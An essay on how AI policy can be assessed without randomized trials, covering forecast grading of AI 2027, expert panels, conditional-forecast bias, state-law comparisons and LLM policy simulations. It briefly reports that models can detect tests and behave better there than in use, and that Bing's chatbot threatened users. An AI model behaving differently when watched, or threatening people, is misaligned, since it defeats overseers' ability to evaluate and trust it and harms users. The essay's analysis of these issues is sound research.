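In *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, Oliver Hanney argues that even a perfect set of trials would leave the largest questions open. Hanney works at VoxDev, which publishes economists' summaries of development research, and he co-wrote the CGD note. He doesn't oppose trials, and he expects economists to run hundreds of good ones on particular AI tools. But he says a finance minister in a poor country needs to know other things, such as whether to borrow to build data centres or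 wait a few years for cheap open models. Hanney's other examples are what will happen to call centre workers in Pakistan and the Philippines if clients abroad switch to AI, and which industries will let poor countries start to grow if robots take over garment factories.

A trial cannot answer these questions because they are about whole economies and about technology that does not exist yet. Hanney thinks development economists have left the subject to people worse placed to judge it. Companies that sell AI have something to gain from their advice, and computer scientists in California often know little about poor countries. His example is *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of the near future with two endings. Humanity goes extinct in one of them, and poverty ends by 2029 in both.

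He wants economists to write scenarios, build models of whole economies and make informed predictions, even if the work is too speculative for a leading journal. He thinks they should be willing to publish an idea when they are 70 to 80 percent sure of it, rather than the 90 to 95 percent they expect of a paper. He also wants them to collect basic facts, such as how many people in poor countries use AI, what it costs them and how well it handles their languages. Tenured economists could start, since a younger economist who spends a year on scenarios may not get a job. He would like more of the work to come from economists in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

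Hanney is right that trials cannot answer these questions, but the alternative, careful reasoning about whole economies, has a poor record, as Rosenstein-Rodan and the World Bank's 1983 forecasters show. Hanney knows that his colleagues gave up grand theories for good reasons. Stating 75 percent confidence is a safeguard only if someone later checks whether such claims come true about three times in four. He proposes one such check, a living review that would compare economists' predictions and update them as evidence arrives.

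## Scoring AI strategy where no trial is possible

Hanney's living review would score economists' predictions against what later happens, which requires no control group. Forecasters have started doing this for AI. There are other substitutes for a trial, several of which have been used to study structural adjustment. With any of these methods, we can't observe what would have happened under a different policy.

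### The grades for AI 2027

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 with dated, numerical predictions, much like the World Bank's growth forecast of 1983. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, graded the first of them the following February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The method is to write down a detailed path, check later whether events are roughly following it, and estimate how fast they are moving along it. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, the scenario has valuations of $500 billion arriving in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after six months, so the pace by a simple count of months is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

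| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The project uses this figure to move its later dates. The scenario reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At the slower pace that takes

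33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months,

which is mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the project moved the date to mid-2030.

Few people who write about AI strategy have offered anything as easy to check. But the project graded its own work, and its choices affected the result. Averaging over categories gives 65 percent, while averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75, and their median is 84. The project prefers 65 because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it considers a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do. That reason is sensible, and 65 is the least flattering of the three figures. Still, an analysis plan written in April 2025 would have settled which figure to use before anyone knew the results.

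Two other grades are just as sensitive. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace in the project's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. One of the graders explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that the grade for uplift, here meaning the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, was low mostly because the project had lowered its estimate of the starting level. METR's first trial with programmers, which found that AI slowed them down, appeared after the scenario. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) conceded that the grade was "arguably" too harsh for this reason. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the project's forecasts slightly earlier again.

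Grading can also show which part of a forecast failed. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of advanced AI depended on spending, the price of computing power and the improvement of algorithms. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she was close on the first two but assumed that algorithms improved by 30 percent a year, when the true rate was about 200 percent.

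The claims that matter most for strategy are harder to grade. Another commenter there points out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intended, until something goes wrong. A two-year scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, also leaves major predictions ungraded. It marks as wrong the prediction that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, but lists the predictions of a formal US government project and of an explosive acceleration in AI progress as open or pending.

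Even if every prediction *AI 2027* made about 2025 had come true, that would not show whether slowing down is the better policy. The scenario's two endings diverge over a decision to slow down, and the events of 2025 are consistent with both.

### Expert panels on AI

A panel spreads the risk of error over many people, and an outside organisation can do the scoring. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts to predict events related to AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The forecasters greatly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

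| Outcome | Superforecasters, % | Experts, % |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

The same people expected too much of green technology. The experts' median forecast was for machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million. Economists who forecast trial results also tend to expect too much, and DellaVigna and Vivalt correct for this by shrinking every forecast. That correction would have made the AI forecasts worse, because they were already too low.

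Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. A strategist who relies on an expert's forecast should still compare it with an extension of the current trend.

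A separate survey of forecasts for 2025 had better results on benchmarks, though forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three. Epoch AI analysed the survey with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* sums up the group's forecast as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

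The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose views about extinction to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and people's estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Optimists and pessimists can therefore both claim that the record does not count against them. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

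The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. An average can hide that disagreement. On a difficult coding test, for example, the typical forecast for 2030 was low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 percent, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Question wording can also mislead. The institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after readers found an error involving a question meant to be settled by people's later judgements rather than by an outside fact.

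### Forecasts with and without a policy

These panels mostly forecast what AI will do, but a government wants to know what a law would change. The obvious remedy is a conditional forecast, in which forecasters state the chance of a disaster by some date if a law passes and the chance if it does not. The government then treats the difference as the law's effect.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures, with AI dangerous in 200 and mild in 800. The law would halve the risk of disaster in every future. Lawmakers are much more likely to pass it where AI is dangerous, because they will have seen warning signs.

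| | Dangerous | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Futures | 200 | 800 |
| Futures in which the law passes | 150 | 50 |
| Risk of disaster without the law | 20% | 4% |
| Risk of disaster with the law | 10% | 2% |

A forecaster who understands all of this would answer

if the law passes: (150 × 10% + 50 × 2%) ÷ 200 = 8 percent

if it does not: (50 × 20% + 750 × 4%) ÷ 800 = 5 percent

Both forecasts are correct, and together they make a law that halves the risk look as if it adds three points. The explanation is selection bias. If lawmakers had not acted in the 200 futures where the law passes, the risk there would have been 16 percent, so

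8 − 5 = (8 − 16) + (16 − 5), or +3 = −8 + 11.

The law's effect is −8 points. The other 11 points are there because danger caused the law.

Scoring the forecasts does not settle whether a law is worth having, because only the forecast for the choice actually made can be checked. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of disaster at 8 percent if the law passes and 5 percent if it does not, while a second says 8 percent and 12 percent. They disagree about whether the law makes disaster less likely. If it passes and no disaster follows, both have a squared error of 0.08², or 0.0064, and the forecasts of 5 and 12 percent are never scored.

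Forecasters can reduce the bias by adding the warning signs to the condition. If everyone knows that AI is dangerous, the forecasts in the example become 10 and 20 percent, and the gap is the true effect. This requires forecasters to know everything lawmakers would react to. Alternatively, a government could promise to decide a few cases by lottery and ask forecasters only about those. That would work for a choice such as which agencies adopt a safety rule first, but in that case the government could run a trial instead. For a national law or a treaty, conditional forecasts are mainly useful for making people state what they think the policy would do.

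### States that adopt rules at different dates

The counterfactual is easier to find when many governments make the same decision at different times, as American states had begun to do by mid-2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, lists several laws. Utah requires chatbots in many settings to disclose that they are AI, Colorado has imposed a duty of care on AI developers and deployers, and California will require digital watermarks from some providers. New York was still considering a bill on safety plans for the most capable models. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

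To estimate the effect of a state law on automated hiring, researchers can use difference-in-differences, as Clemens and Demombynes did for the Millennium Villages, with states that have no such law as the comparison. They have to leave out states that adopted one earlier, because the law may still be changing outcomes there. Suppose that complaints about automated hiring would stay at 100 in two states without a law, and that a law reduces them by another 5 each year it is in force. If one state adopts the law a year before the other, complaints fall by 5 in both states during the second state's first year with the law, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the second state's law had no effect.

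| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early state (law in 2026) | 100 | 95 | 90 | 85 |
| Late state (law in 2028) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

From 2025 to 2026, complaints fall by 5 in the early state and don't change in the late one, which gives the correct effect of −5. From 2027 to 2028, they fall by 5 in both. A researcher who uses the early state as the comparison for the late one would conclude that the late state's law did nothing. The early state's complaints are still falling because of its own law, so they no longer show what happens without a law.

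These laws are too new for researchers to have scored much with them. Comparing states can eventually help score rules on how local businesses use AI, such as whether chatbot labels reduce complaints about deception. It is much less suitable for rules on the companies that build the most capable models, because a developer sells the same model in every state. A safety rule in California also changes what people in Texas use, so Texas is no longer an untreated group. Bommasani and colleagues hope that state laws will have effects nationwide and that states will align their rules. These outcomes would benefit companies or the public, but they would also remove the differences between states that researchers need.

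Counts of reported harms can also mislead. A law that requires companies to report incidents will raise the number of known incidents even if it prevents many of them, so the state with the better law can look worse. And states may legislate after a scandal, which would bias the comparison in the same way that danger biased the conditional forecasts.

### Historical cases and simulated policies

Other technologies went through similar arguments, and their outcomes are known. Bommasani and colleagues examine three cases at moments when regulation could have made a difference:

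- **The internet.** Its designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student's program, meant to count connected machines, compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The weaknesses remained after the network became commercial.
- **Tobacco.** Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while in public they stressed the uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line of warning on each pack.
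- **Fossil fuels.** A 1968 report for an oil industry group linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company described such projections as speculative.

The conclusion is that governments should act early, require disclosure and have outsiders check companies' claims. Three shorter cases, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, are examples of rules that worked without crippling an industry.

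The six cases show that companies sometimes hide what they know, but they cannot show how often early action is worthwhile, because none involves a warning that proved false or a rule that did more harm than good. Pritchett's list of countries that accelerated growth had the same defect. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They do not assume that AI companies have the motives of tobacco companies, and they note that a seat belt rule can apply within one country, while AI crosses borders.

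ExxonMobil's climate simulations deserve some trust because their forecasts came true and because the physics of carbon dioxide does not depend on what people think. A simulation of an AI policy has to predict how people and companies would respond, which is much harder.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, tried it for three harms from AI in the media, including political manipulation. They began with short stories about each harm, set in the United States about five years ahead. Members of the public had proposed remedies, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. A language model rewrote each story as if a chosen set of remedies were in force, and then rated the old and new versions for how severe the harm was and how many people it affected. The score for a set of remedies was

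score = α × (fall in harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support)

Barnett and her co-authors estimated the remedies' costs themselves, and the public rated the remedies. A policymaker chooses the weights α, β and γ. The 31 remedies for political manipulation can form 2³¹, or over two billion, possible sets, so a search program repeatedly kept the best sets and recombined them.

The program's choices depended heavily on the weights. When all three were equal, it usually chose only one or two remedies. When only harm counted, it chose 11 on average, and severity fell by 1.76 points on a five-point scale. Giving harm half of the weight cut severity by 1.58 points, about 90 percent as much, with only five remedies. When the program ignored cost, two-thirds of its runs included a remedy that Barnett and colleagues had ruled out as illegal or technically impossible.

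This is a cheap way to organize a discussion, at $60 to $180 per run. It does not score policies, because the calculation uses no outcomes. Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived harm, not actual harm. If the prompt says a labelling rule is in force, the model will tend to write a story in which the labels work, but a government needs to know whether they would work. The model's ratings tracked average human ratings fairly well, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.79. But in the larger of the two sets of human ratings, people barely agreed with one another.

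### Short-run measures

Real outcomes are better evidence than stories, but the ones that matter most may take decades or happen only once. Researchers can instead measure something sooner, such as incidents, safety test scores or the flaws that auditors find. As with the surrogate index, this assumes that the policy affects the later outcome only through the early measures. It also assumes that the relationship between the early measures and the later outcome will stay the same as AI changes. Researchers can't estimate that relationship from past cases, because advanced AI has not arrived before.

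A clean record is an especially poor substitute for a trial. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded in 1986. If every launch had carried a 28 percent chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20 (0.72⁹ = 0.05). Nine safe launches therefore rule out only risks above about 28 percent per launch, which no engineer would have accepted anyway.

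Casper and colleagues cite a study that found many tests meant to measure safety mostly measured how capable a model was. If a country passed a safety law and test scores then rose, the cause could be that newer models are more capable. Bommasani and colleagues add that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a model might behave better in the test than in use. A fall in reported incidents can also mislead, because companies punished for incidents might keep having them but report fewer.

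Even measures of progress can conflict. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI doubled their coding speed, while METR's first trial, in a different setting, found a slowdown. The AI Futures Project points out that even a true doubling of coding speed would make AI research much less than twice as fast, because researchers also have to wait for computing power. The project uses the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to predict when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. That measure has a long trend behind it, but the project expects task length to become harder to measure as models improve.

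### Waiting for evidence

If every substitute for a trial has such gaps, a government has to decide how much evidence to wait for. This became a political question in California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety practices of frontier AI developers, and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Soon afterwards, 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, argued that policies that commit a government to more should require stronger evidence of risk.

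Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that policy should rest on evidence from transparent, replicable methods and on general agreement among experts. The best argument for this is that governments can easily get early rules wrong, since preventive measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If early choices about AI are as hard to undo as those about the internet were, bad rules will be hard to reverse, as well as bad technology. *The California Report* also advises policymakers to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond what a search engine already allows.

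Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is not a fair sample. Companies hold most of it and publish what suits them. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because a court might see the documents. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. A government that waits for proof may therefore wait longest where companies have the most to hide. Tobacco and oil companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades.

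Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by making them register models or report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules at once, because those produce the evidence. They list 15 process rules, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By February 2025 the European Union had adopted 14 of them at least in part, and Britain only one.

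Parts of their case are weaker. They ask readers to guess whether old quotations came from debates about tobacco, climate or AI, and the quotations are strikingly similar, but people have presumably also called for more evidence about dangers that turned out to be imaginary. They report that five of the 17 researchers had not disclosed ties to companies. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. They also call the cost of registration practically negligible, whereas Bommasani and colleagues warn that burdensome rules can protect large companies from small ones.

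An invented example shows where each side is right. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real, and a strict rule against it costs $50 billion. If the danger is real, starting the rule now prevents $400 billion of harm, while starting it in a year prevents $300 billion.

strict rule now: 0.1 × 400 − 50 = −$10 billion

wait a year and act only on proof: 0.1 × (300 − 50) = $25 billion

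Waiting is better, as Bommasani would expect, provided that proof of a real danger always arrives. If companies keep the evidence to themselves and proof arrives only one time in five, waiting is worth 0.2 × 25, or $5 billion. A reporting rule that costs $2 billion and raises the chance of proof to four in five is worth

0.8 × 25 − 2 = $18 billion,

as Casper would expect. But if the chance of danger is 30 percent, the strict rule is worth $70 billion now, and reporting followed by waiting is worth $58 billion. The answer depends on a probability about which experts disagree widely, and forecasting records have not yet shown whom to believe.

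The two sides agree more on reporting than their papers' titles suggest. *The California Report* counts prediction, history and simulation as evidence, and notes that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do harm. It recommends disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, much as Casper and colleagues do.

They still differ over what should justify a limit on what companies may build. Bommasani favors consensus, on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. That panel has produced six assessment reports in 37 years, but AI companies release new flagship models every few months. Bommasani admits that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, and he wants researchers to pursue both more aggressively. Neither he nor Casper and colleagues say how much evidence would be enough for a substantive rule. A legislature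 could settle this beforehand by naming the test result that would trigger a limit. Many AI companies have published such thresholds for themselves, but Bommasani and colleagues write that it remains to be seen whether the companies will be held to them.
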